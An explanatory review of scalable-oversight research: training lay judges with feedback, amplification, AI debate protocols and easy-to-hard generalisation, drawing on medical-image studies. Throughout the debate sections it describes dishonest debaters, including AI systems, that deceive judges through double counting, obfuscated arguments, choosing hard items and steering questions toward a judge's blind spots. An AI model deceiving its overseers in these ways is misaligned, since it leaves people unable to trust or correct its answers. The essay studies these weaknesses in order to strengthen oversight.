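Khan's debate judges got feedback only on easy questions and then had to judge hard ones. Similarly, in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) trained one group only on mammograms that a separate study had found relatively clear-cut. They report that this training improved people's ability to tell normal mammograms from those showing a tumour. Their explanation is that people judge a new case by recalling a few old ones more or less at random, so recalling ambiguous ones will mislead them.

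Roads and colleagues looked at the order of training. They first needed a measure of how hard each image was, and found one that doesn't require testing trained people or asking experts to rank the images. They showed 112 untrained online workers sets of skin lesions, asked which looked most alike, and used the answers to estimate how similar any two images appear. The ease of an image is then

ease = (total similarity to images with the same diagnosis) / (total similarity to all other images)

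The collection had nearly equal numbers of melanomas and harmless lesions, so an ease near 0.5 means an image looks about as much like one group as the other. The easy images in training averaged 0.72. The hard melanomas averaged 0.49. The hard harmless lesions averaged 0.43, so they looked more like melanomas than like other harmless lesions. The images came from Google searches, and their labels relied on one dermatologist's check of the diagnoses, which removed 11 doubtful images. Doctors normally settle a diagnosis of melanoma by biopsy. Of the studies of real images described here, only Jacoby and Kellman's used biopsies for its labels, and only where a biopsy was appropriate.

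Sixty-two students each did 384 training trials with feedback. Half of them went from easy to medium to hard images, and the rest did the reverse. Both groups improved by about the same amount on 48 new images. The group that started with easy images did better on the medium ones during training, but this advantage had disappeared by the test.

Training made the students better on average, but it also made their mistakes more predictable, and this less prominent result matters more for lay judges. Before training, the ease of an image had almost no relation to how many students got it right (r = 0.15). Afterwards the relation was strong (r = 0.66). The students probably improved most on images that looked typical of their group and least on those that looked like the other group. A test with many typical images would therefore show a large improvement and could hide how little had changed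 on the images where an expert is most needed.

Every student in that experiment trained on both easy and hard images, so the experiment can't show whether training on hard images alone would have worked as well. Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2026), in *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, included a group trained only on hard images, though the images were much simpler. People had to say which way a striped patch was tilted from a reference angle, by either 5 degrees (easy) or 1 degree (hard). The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the right answers for certain.

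One group practised only on hard patches, one practised on easy patches and then hard ones, and one practised on both in random order. All three then took a hard test with a new reference angle and the patches in a different part of the screen. Both groups that had practised on easy patches did significantly better than the group that had seen only hard ones, although they had spent half their time on easy patches. Easy-first and mixed training did not differ (p = 0.84), but results varied more from person to person in the mixed group. People who did relatively well on the easy patches early on tended to do better in the final test (r = 0.45).

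Volk and colleagues think that people learn to use the one feature that matters, here the angle, when the task is easy, but tend to use whatever else happens to help with those particular patches when it is hard. These extra clues stop working when the setting changes. Their evidence for this explanation comes from artificial neural networks, which, unlike people, did better with easy-first training than with mixed training.

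If they are right, easy practice should help with hard items when the same feature decides both, as when a 1-degree tilt is just a smaller version of a 5-degree tilt. But a mole that looks like a melanoma differs from a typical mole in more than degree, and someone who has learned the typical look will be more likely to get it wrong. Khan's stories were closer to the tilt example, since a genuine quotation was good evidence whether or not the question was hard. None of these experiments supports training judges on hard cases alone or shows that easy cases are enough, so including both seems safest when someone has labelled the hard ones.

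Variety within the training set may matter less than one would expect. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained novices over four sessions to say which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour, and where. One group saw 30 images six times each, and another saw 60 images three times each. Both groups improved, and the improvement carried over to new X-rays about equally well.

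Trainees lose some of the skill after training ends. When 52 of Roads's students took the test again two weeks later, both groups did worse. Those who had started with easy images kept more of their accuracy on the easy and medium images, but there was no significant difference on the hard ones. The equipment may explain part of the decline, because the students took the first tests in the laboratory and the last one at home, on their own screens. The review *Is ultrasound training sustainable?* (2025) found that healthcare trainees' ability to interpret ultrasound images fell by a median of about 8%, and the drop was much the same whether or not their course included hands-on practice. These losses are not alarming, but a company that trains judges once and uses them for months should expect to retrain them.

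### From images to arguments

Training with feedback takes much less time on images than on arguments. Marris's first group graded 500 livers, including the tests, in about an hour, or roughly seven seconds each. A debate in Khan's format can run to 900 words. Reading 400 of them at 250 words a minute would take about 24 hours, not counting time to think, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. Khan's judges got feedback on 24 debates and consultancies in total. Marris's trainees made their quick early progress within 100 trials, and judges of arguments may never get even that far.

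Arguments also have fewer features in common than medical images do. Every liver in Marris's study had blood vessels and background tissue to compare. A debate about contract law and one about surgery may share only habits of argument, such as dodging a question, and a judge who learns to spot those will still not know whether a claim about surgery is true. Irving and Askell hoped that skill in weighing arguments would carry over from one subject to another, but visual skill mostly doesn't carry over. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, a review of research on observation training, reports that radiologists were better than other people at finding faint dots in test X-rays, but not at finding hidden objects in ordinary pictures. Reasoning skill may carry over better than visual skill, but the experiments on images give no reason to assume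 that it does.

Schaekermann's experiment comes closest to training on arguments, because the generalists read experts' reasons about one case and then judged a matching one. Carro's similar test with debates was inconclusive. The generalists had several advantages over Carro's judges: professional training, test cases that closely matched the ones they had studied, and specialists who were honestly trying to agree. Even with these advantages, their accuracy improved on only one disease out of four. Judges who read a debate in which one side is trying to mislead them will probably learn less.

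Laypeople can do well with expert text when the wording reveals the answer. In *Effectively Crowdsourcing Radiology Report Annotations*, Cocos, Masino and colleagues had online workers label sentences from radiologists' reports as normal or abnormal, with only brief instructions and some examples. The workers were right 93% of the time. But a program that only rates how positive or negative a sentence sounds got 70% right after the researchers replaced a few misleading terms such as "unremarkable". Unlike a radiologist writing an honest report, a dishonest debater has reason to disguise bad findings with cheerful language, and could easily fool a judge who had learned to rely on tone.

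Such an attack could use the gain on an ultrasound machine, which controls the brightness of the image. Suppose a novice has learned from several hundred liver scans that bright tissue means fat. The rule works as long as operators set their machines normally. Turning up the gain could make a healthy liver look diseased to the novice, but a radiologist would notice the setting and allow for it. No patient does this, so the novice's rule remains useful in a clinic. An AI system trained on a judge's verdicts, however, could find such a weakness even if nobody had stated the judge's rule. The judge, who can't state the rule either, may not notice when it stops working.

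An opponent that can choose which items the judge sees can lower the judge's accuracy without inventing anything new. Imagine a trained judge who is right on 90% of easy items, 75% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge scores about 72%. If the opponent learns to produce only hard items, the score falls to 50%, although the judge's skill hasn't changed. Roads's results suggest that training may widen the difference between easy and hard items, which would give the opponent more to exploit.

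Judges could respond by practising on the items the opponent has just used to fool them. That might work for a while, since people in all these experiments improved quickly at first. But each new round of practice needs fresh items with correct labels, and these are the items judges most need an expert to label.

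## Amplification and the splitting of hard judgments into easy ones

When nobody can label the hard items, another approach is to split each hard question into smaller ones until an untrained person can easily answer each one. Someone choosing between two designs for a city's transit system could ask which costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each, then split those questions again. The smallest questions, which a person answers directly, are called leaf questions. If laypeople answer them reliably and someone combines the answers correctly, nobody has to learn the hard distinction.

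### Amplification step by step

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the transit example and describe how to train a model this way. Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question and writes a useful subquestion, which the model answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person writes an answer to the original question.
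2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers.
3. This imitator and the main model work through many more questions together.
4. The main model learns to give the pair's answers in one step, without the subquestions.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into pieces the model can handle, and the model learns those answers too. Beth Barnes, who worked on these methods at OpenAI, described the result on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a growing tree. One model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who can delegate to that model, and so on. Eventually, a single model should answer roughly as a very large team of people would.

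Nobody compares the final answers with an expert label. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the results. The team needn't be efficient, because the model has something to learn from if ten copies working together do even slightly better than one.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model saw a table that linked each of 64 items to another item and had to say where a chain of up to 63 links would end. This question can be split by finding where half the links lead, then following the same number again from there. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of them.

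A fixed program did the splitting, and the leaf questions (which item does this one link to?) always got the correct answer straight from the table. No people took part, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split real problems. They also don't show how well the method works when the people answering leaf questions make mistakes.

### How small errors add up

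If people had looked up the links and got each one right 98% of the time, they would have followed a chain of 63 links correctly only 28% of the time. When a conclusion depends on every one of n leaf questions, and a judge answers each correctly with probability p, the chance of getting them all right is pⁿ, assuming the mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy on each leaf question | All 20 right | All 100 right |
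|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A jury can help a great deal if its judges err independently. If three such judges are each right on 98% of leaf questions, their majority is right on 99.9% of them, and gets all 20 right about 98% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, they do no better than one judge, who gets all 20 right 67% of the time. If half of each judge's mistakes are shared with the others, the majority gets all 20 right about 81% of the time. Adding more judges could not raise that above 82%, because they would all be wrong about the same 1% of questions.

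The structure of the argument matters as much as the judge's accuracy. If a conclusion holds as long as most of 20 independent pieces of evidence do, judges with an 80% chance of being right on each piece will judge a majority correctly 99.7% of the time. If the conclusion instead depends on every step in a chain of 20, judges with the same accuracy will get all the steps right only about 1% of the time.

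For chains like that, training helps most when judges are already very accurate. Going from 98% to 99% on each leaf question raises the chance of getting all 20 right by 15 points. The improvement from 50% to 55% that Clark's readers got from worked examples would leave that chance near zero. Splitting a question helps only if laypeople almost never get the pieces wrong.

### Debate as a search for one disputed step

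Debate can avoid most of the leaf questions. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), has the debaters take turns making short statements, which they can use to narrow their disagreement round by round until it concerns something small enough for the judge to check. If each round halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater submits a large change to some software, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's live system uses a different version of the library.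 The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be short even when the version a person could check is too long for anyone to write down. Debate would let the AI use its short reasoning as a guide to the long version.

In debate, the judge decides only one leaf question, so whether errors accumulate depends on how well the opponent who chooses that question can predict the judge's mistakes. If an honest debater's argument has 20 true steps and the judge has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each one, an opponent who disputes a step at random will win 2% of the time. An opponent who knows in advance which steps the judge will get wrong can win whenever there is at least one, which is 33% of the time, the same failure rate as if the judge had to decide all 20 steps.

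### Debates about physics

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the short, tricky physics problems the team used, which needed few calculations. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Only the debaters understood the physics. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

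Free-form debates were unreliable. Online workers rushed through the task, but the problem remained when smart, motivated judges questioned the debaters for about an hour. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, ask a different one, or keep returning to the most convincing part of the case.

The team then made the format stricter. Each debater supported their position with two to four claims and could object to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the final round. Judges were to assume that at least one debater never lied, so they could settle a debate by catching one side in a lie. The team thought this was much easier than weighing two complete cases.

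This format had a weakness of its own, which the team illustrated with prime numbers. There are four primes up to ten (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater who claims there are five can say that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, counting 5 in both ranges. Whichever range the opponent disputes, the debater includes 5 in it, which makes that count correct. The judge decides only one of the two claims, so the double counting goes unnoticed. In the physics debates, "the iceberg's displacement" could include or leave out the air trapped in the ice, and the dishonest debater switched between the two meanings as needed.

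The team's remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a claim, the organisers save a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which has to commit to an answer (for example, on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5) without knowing what part of the argument is under attack. If several copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

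Software debaters are easy to copy but people can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes. If an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can go back to the original claim, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who has been out of the room can answer from the debater's notes. The researchers had not tried the second idea when they published it.

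They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but gave no success rates. UK AISI notes that more recent human debates, such as Michael's, have not used it, and lists reproducing its benefits with people as an open problem. The evidence that the weakness exists is stronger than the evidence that cross-examination fixes it, because one clear example is enough to show that a trick can work.

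### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Even with these rules, a dishonest debater had another way to win, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but the argument is so long that neither can find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a huge number that can quickly be shown not to be prime but that nobody knows how to factor. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors below some value X and none above X either. At least one of those claims must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing something about the factors. If the opponent picks a half at random, the dishonest debater splits it in two and makes the same claim about each part. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because an argument about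 factors looks so different from the honest one. But they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they had been studying.

To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true claim can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first is false, but the second is true, because in formal logic a false claim implies anything. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, so each round doubles the number of steps but leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and an opponent who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

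A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Two honest physics arguments each had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was filled in. The leaf questions were not easy either, because the two sides disagreed at most about whether a claim was certain or 96% likely, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Even a judge who could see whether similar claims came true would need to see 74 true ones in a row to be 95% confident that such claims were true more than 96% of the time.

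Differences this small also cause problems with scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by a rule that penalises overconfidence heavily in the few cases where the claim is false.

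The team had already begun to select judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. But better judges would not have solved the main problem, because when neither debater can find the flaw, the transcript doesn't contain the information that even a well-trained judge would need.

It is less certain how common such arguments would be. The researchers worked with a small set of problems and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. A commenter suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's to show its gaps. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

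She also thought amplification has an equivalent problem. A person might split a question into pieces that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree could look just like one that leads to the right answer. Nobody could reliably tell the two apart without checking the whole tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, Alice, splits the question into claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and at the end a person judges a question that isn't split any further.

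Consider four claims of which exactly one is false, though nobody knows which. Bob can give each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.25 when the claim turns out true and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average, she gains

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

She does no better by saying that the estimate is too high. But if all four claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.25 every time. The rule therefore rewards her for knowing that her claims are true, but not for making an argument whose flaw she can't find either.

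The protocol has a weakness, because Bob can also use small doubts against a true argument. If Alice's argument consists of 20 true claims, all of them necessary, Bob can give each a 95% chance of being true while insisting that exactly one is false. He then rejects her conclusion completely, but she can show only that his probability for any one claim is off by 0.05. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong.

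A chain of 20 necessary steps has a ρ of 20. The paper's example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4.

To make up for Bob's ability to spread doubt, rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each round. An honest Alice is then guaranteed an average reward of at least

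1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the depth of the tree of questions. With a depth of 3, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/160,000 for the 20-step chain, when a single leaf question can be worth up to 1. The reward for honesty could be very hard to detect in training. The upper limit on Bob's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That is about 4,000 for four claims and about 10¹⁸ for 20, so each split has to be small.

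Alice must also be able to answer every question that her argument raises. If no stable argument of this kind exists, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true. This errs on the side of caution, but it would leave many correct answers unrewarded. The proof also defines the person's answers to leaf questions as correct, so it offers no protection against a judge who gets them wrong.

The original paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects by using a different definition of stability. As of May 2026, UK AISI's agenda described the protocol as empirically untested and called for a trial with people. The proof shows how a program with more computing power than Alice can find suitable probabilities for Bob. Only a trial would show whether human debaters can estimate such probabilities well for dozens of small claims.

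### Errors where the debaters steer

Geoffrey Irving addresses mistakes at the leaves in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. His protocol, in which Bob may tamper with a small share of the human answers, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. But he warns that whether this holds depends on which questions one counts, because people may do well on the questions they normally receive and much worse on those that trained debaters lead them to.

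Suppose ε is 1%, so a judge would get 100 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong. If those 100 have something in common, such as a misleading use of percentages, debaters who benefit from the judge's mistakes may learn to raise questions like them. If a fifth of leaf questions are now of this kind, the judge gets 20% of all leaf questions wrong instead of 1%.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions chosen by debaters |
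|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single leaf question | 1% | 20% |
| Right on all 20 leaf questions | 82% | 1% |

A test on ordinary questions would not reveal the problem, because it would not measure the judge's error rate on the questions the debaters choose. If experts checked 299 answers to ordinary questions and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the judge's error rate was below 1% on such questions only.

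In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and more time can produce better answers, which give some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could choose ε by its effect on performance, raising it until the system stops making progress and then reducing it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

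His first option brings back expert labels, but only for a sample of small questions, where experts are more likely to be right. It seems better than the second option, which finds the largest error rate the system can guard against while remaining useful but doesn't measure human error. People may well be wrong more often than that rate.

Dai also objected that the questions that matter to any one debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and Irving's reply doesn't address this. If Bob may reject 1% of all questions, he might be able to reject every one that supports Alice's case, and she would lose even when she was right. Taking the 1% from only the questions that come up in debates would make this harder for Bob, and researchers can identify these by running the trained debaters. But the mix of questions changes whenever the debaters learn something new, so each measurement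 soon goes out of date.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Most debate theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In practice, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some of those verdicts are wrong.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, a debater called the Proposer answers a series of questions. After each answer, the Proposer and a Responder exchange arguments and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer. A mistake is an answer that differs from the truth, whatever the judge decided. The number d is how many mistakes the best fixed strategy might have to make before it has learned the task, if every verdict is reliable.

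If k of the verdicts are wrong, then for some tasks every possible learner will make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each answer, the number of mistakes grows only roughly as k plus smaller terms. With 50 wrong verdicts and a d of 10, and ignoring constant factors, that means about 80 mistakes in ordinary learning and about 500 in debate. Over 10,000 questions, a judge who is wrong 0.5% of the time could produce a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

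The lower limit comes from tasks the researchers constructed to be difficult, and real judges' mistakes may do less damage. Lechner and colleagues also prove that a suitable method makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. Still, the lower limit is a good reason not to treat a judge's error rate as an estimate of the trained model's error rate.

Lechner and colleagues also find that competition between debaters can hinder learning. In one of their examples, competing debaters may give wrong answers half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. In another, the Responder's losses are measured in a way that gives it no reason to object, so a Proposer that happens to start with a wrong answer may never learn that it is wrong. They suggest that developers explore training with cooperating models. But cooperation assumes that both models will help the judge reach the truth,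 and debate was meant for models that can't be trusted to do that.

### What to train judges on

If splitting works, judges should practise on the small leaf questions it produces rather than the original hard distinction. These questions should come from debaters who have learned to win, because ordinary questions would rarely test the judge's weak spots (only one in a hundred would if ε is 1%). Experts could label leaf questions more reliably than whole arguments, and probably faster.

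Judges also need to check how the parts of an argument fit together. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could mislead while making only true claims, so they let the honest debater dispute whether the claims together supported the conclusion. Teachers could easily write exercises for this skill by taking sound arguments and removing a necessary step or changing the meaning of a word halfway through. The skill is also one of the more plausible candidates for transfer between subjects, since a missing step can look similar in law and in physics, but none of the human experiments has tested whether it transfers.

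Choosing how to split the question may be the hardest part to teach. The GPQA question about two quantum states becomes simple arithmetic once somebody asks how a state's lifetime limits the precision of its energy, but a layperson wouldn't know to ask that. In the physics debates, the dishonest side often divided the problem wrongly and then made true statements within that framework. A judge could answer every smallest subquestion correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, in which case expertise would be needed to split the question rather than to answer the subquestions.

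Some expert judgments may not split at all. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson with the same confidence. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another won't, but have no argument for it beyond that experience. The team also dropped a question about the behavior of a Slinky, a coiled spring toy. Videos showed the answer, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation, so they had no argument to split into easier judgments.

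Medical images probably pose the same difficulty. Marris's radiologists interpreted each feature of a fatty liver in light of the other features and the ultrasound machine's settings, and novices did not clearly benefit from learning the features one at a time. To test splitting directly, researchers could ask some lay judges a separate question about each feature and another about the machine's settings, then combine their answers with a fixed formula. Other lay judges would grade the whole image after the same amount of practice. If the formula came closer to the radiologists' grades, splitting would have captured something that practice on whole images had not.

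## Ways to do without a trained lay judge

Training a judge with feedback requires expert labels. Marris's trainees practised on livers that five radiologists had already graded, and a developer with labels like that could use them to train a model instead. The case for doing so is strong, because short training raised accuracy by only about five points for Clark's readers of machine-written text and ten for Milička's. People also forget some of what they learn within weeks, and each new judge has to be trained from the beginning, whereas a trained model can be copied at almost no cost. But every alternative to the trained lay judge still depends on somebody's judgment, and a mistake in that judgment may be harder to notice.

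### Training a model on easy answers

People could label only the items they can label reliably, in the hope that a model trained on those labels also does well on harder items. This kind of transfer was unreliable in people who learned to read medical images. Language models have an advantage because they have learned a great deal about the hard items before being trained on the easy ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much a model loses by learning only from easy examples. In one test, Llama-2-70b, a model from 2023, saw ten high-school science questions with their answers and then had to answer college questions. They compared its accuracy with what it managed after ten college examples, and with no examples at all:

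share of gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with none)

The share was usually between 70% and 100%, whether the measure of difficulty was school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps.

Easy examples can recover a high share of the gap and still leave a model often wrong. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap, but the model is still wrong 42% of the time. The share also fell as the easy examples got easier, from 74% after eighth-grade examples to 57% after third-grade ones on the college questions. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim to have taught it new skills. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen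 some of the test questions before.

Labels for easy questions are cheaper and more often correct than labels for hard ones. When hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels were also the better choice when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. But Hase and colleagues treated these errors as noise. A mistake that most people share on easy questions is more dangerous, because the model could repeat it on hard questions, where nobody would catch it.

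### Evaluators and generators

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model on competition mathematics problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. Generators wrote solutions, and evaluators scored them, usually step by step. Both were trained only on levels 1 to 3, then tested on all five.

Sun and colleagues thought an evaluator's skill might carry over where a generator's doesn't, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. To test this, they had a generator write many solutions to each problem and took a vote on the answer. Weighting each vote by the evaluator's score beat a simple majority, by a larger margin on the hard problems. They concluded that evaluators transfer better than generators.

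They then used the evaluator to train a generator, rewarding it for solutions that scored well, including solutions to hard problems for which it had no answers. The table gives the share of problems that a small, seven-billion-parameter generator solved in one attempt.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, then rewards from the evaluator | 45.4% | 14.9% |
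| Second set of easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then rewards from the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The published percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the gains on those were seven more correct answers in one case and three in the other, which could be chance. With the second set, another training method that used only easy questions also reached 16.0%.

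The evidence from programming is a little better. A larger model solved 6% of 300 interview-level problems when it chose the most likely word at every step. It solved 10.7% when it wrote 16 programs for each problem and an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked one.

In this method, people mark the steps of easy solutions, though for one of the two sets a program estimated the marks. If people accept a bad step, the evaluator learns to accept it too, and the generator is then rewarded for taking it on problems that nobody checks.

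### Later results with other models

Sun's hard problems are no longer hard for current models. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) found in pilot runs for *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's small models, already scored close to perfect on a multiple-choice version of the same collection. Newer tests of easy-to-hard training have given conflicting results about how well it works.

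Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are the most sceptical. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six collections from the answers of more than 4,000 language models, using a formula from school testing:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal and about an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. The researchers sorted each collection into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the distance between levels grew, and the models sometimes did worse than with no training.

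The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, which are only weakly related to what models find hard. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models in one collection of maths problems (0.49) but not in another (−0.08). Questions that people call hard may therefore include many that a model finds easy, and transfer to those is not much of an achievement. Both measures matter for oversight, because difficulty for people determines which questions they can label, and difficulty for the model probably determines how well training on those labels will generalise to harder questions.

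The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on easy planning tasks and tested on ones with more steps. Every training method except plain fine-tuning helped on the harder tasks, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, helped most. Transfer was much weaker when the same procedure appeared in a different form. An overseer would need to transfer its training both to longer tasks and to different forms, since hard items in real work rarely look like longer versions of easy ones.

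Training on mixed difficulties seems safer. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), one model learned mathematics from another, and training on only grade-school problems or only extremely hard ones generally gave worse results than training on a varied set. Developers would therefore want at least some labels for hard items, which they had hoped to avoid. Kordi's largest model had 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

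### Why the method needs hard answers

Every number in these experiments comes from marking answers to hard questions against an answer key. The recovered gap can't be calculated without one, because all three accuracy figures in its formula are for hard questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this limits them to questions people have already labelled reliably, and that their results may not hold for unsolved scientific problems.

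A developer could measure transfer on questions up to the hardest that experts can label, and assume that it continues on harder ones. The fall from 74% to 57% is a reason to doubt that assumption, although it came from making the training questions easier, not the test questions harder. Experts could also label a sample of hard items only for testing. If the model is right about 80% of the time, 400 such items would measure its accuracy to within about four percentage points either way. But if the experts make the same mistake as the model, it will be counted as a correct answer.

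Deciding which items are easy also takes expertise, because nobody can tell from laypeople's answers alone whether experts would agree. A question that misleads nearly all laypeople will look easy and go into the training set with the wrong label.

### Sending experts the doubtful items

If experts are scarce, a company could have lay judges decide the items they are confident about and send the rest to experts. Khan's debate judges were at least 75% sure of their verdict on 65% of the finished debates, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If experts had decided the other 35% and been right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 94%.

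The experts would never see the lay judges' confident mistakes, which make up nearly four of the remaining six percentage points of error in this example. Khan's judges were also unusually good at knowing when they might be wrong. Carro's judges were worse, and Milička's readers without feedback were usually wrong when they felt most certain. With judges like those, routing by confidence could send experts the items on which they are least needed.

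Disagreement between lay judges is another possible signal, but it fails when they share a false belief. To guard against this, the company can also send the experts a small random sample of confident verdicts. If 6% of confident verdicts are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. If the experts recognise it, the company at least learns that it can't trust its judges' confidence.

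Routing makes noticing doubtful cases one of the main skills a lay judge needs to learn, along with telling sound answers from flawed ones.

### Experts who can only rule things out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues worked out how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial verdicts.

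Their method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives the full answer and a "no" rules out one option. When the model is wrong, it will sometimes have chosen the option that was ruled out. With K options, this happens once in every K − 1 wrong answers on average, so

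A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where A is the model's accuracy and q is how often it avoids the option ruled out. If there are four options and the model avoids the excluded one 95% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. Nobody needs to know the right answers.

Ruling out one option gives much less information than naming the right one. To measure a model's accuracy as precisely as with n full labels, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. With four options and a model that is right 80% of the time, that is 3.5 times as many labels. In one of Yin's tests, a model sorted financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time, so using exclusions alone would take about 71 times as many.

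In tests on medical abstracts, the method scored 68.8% with exclusions alone, close to the 70.4% from full labels. But Yin and colleagues generated the "yes" and "no" verdicts from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so every verdict was correct.

Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 2% of exclusions wrongly rule out the correct answer, the estimate for a model that is 85% accurate falls to about 80% with four options and about 60% with sixteen. Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to choose between designs for AI systems, where a wrong exclusion would favor designs that avoid the right answer.

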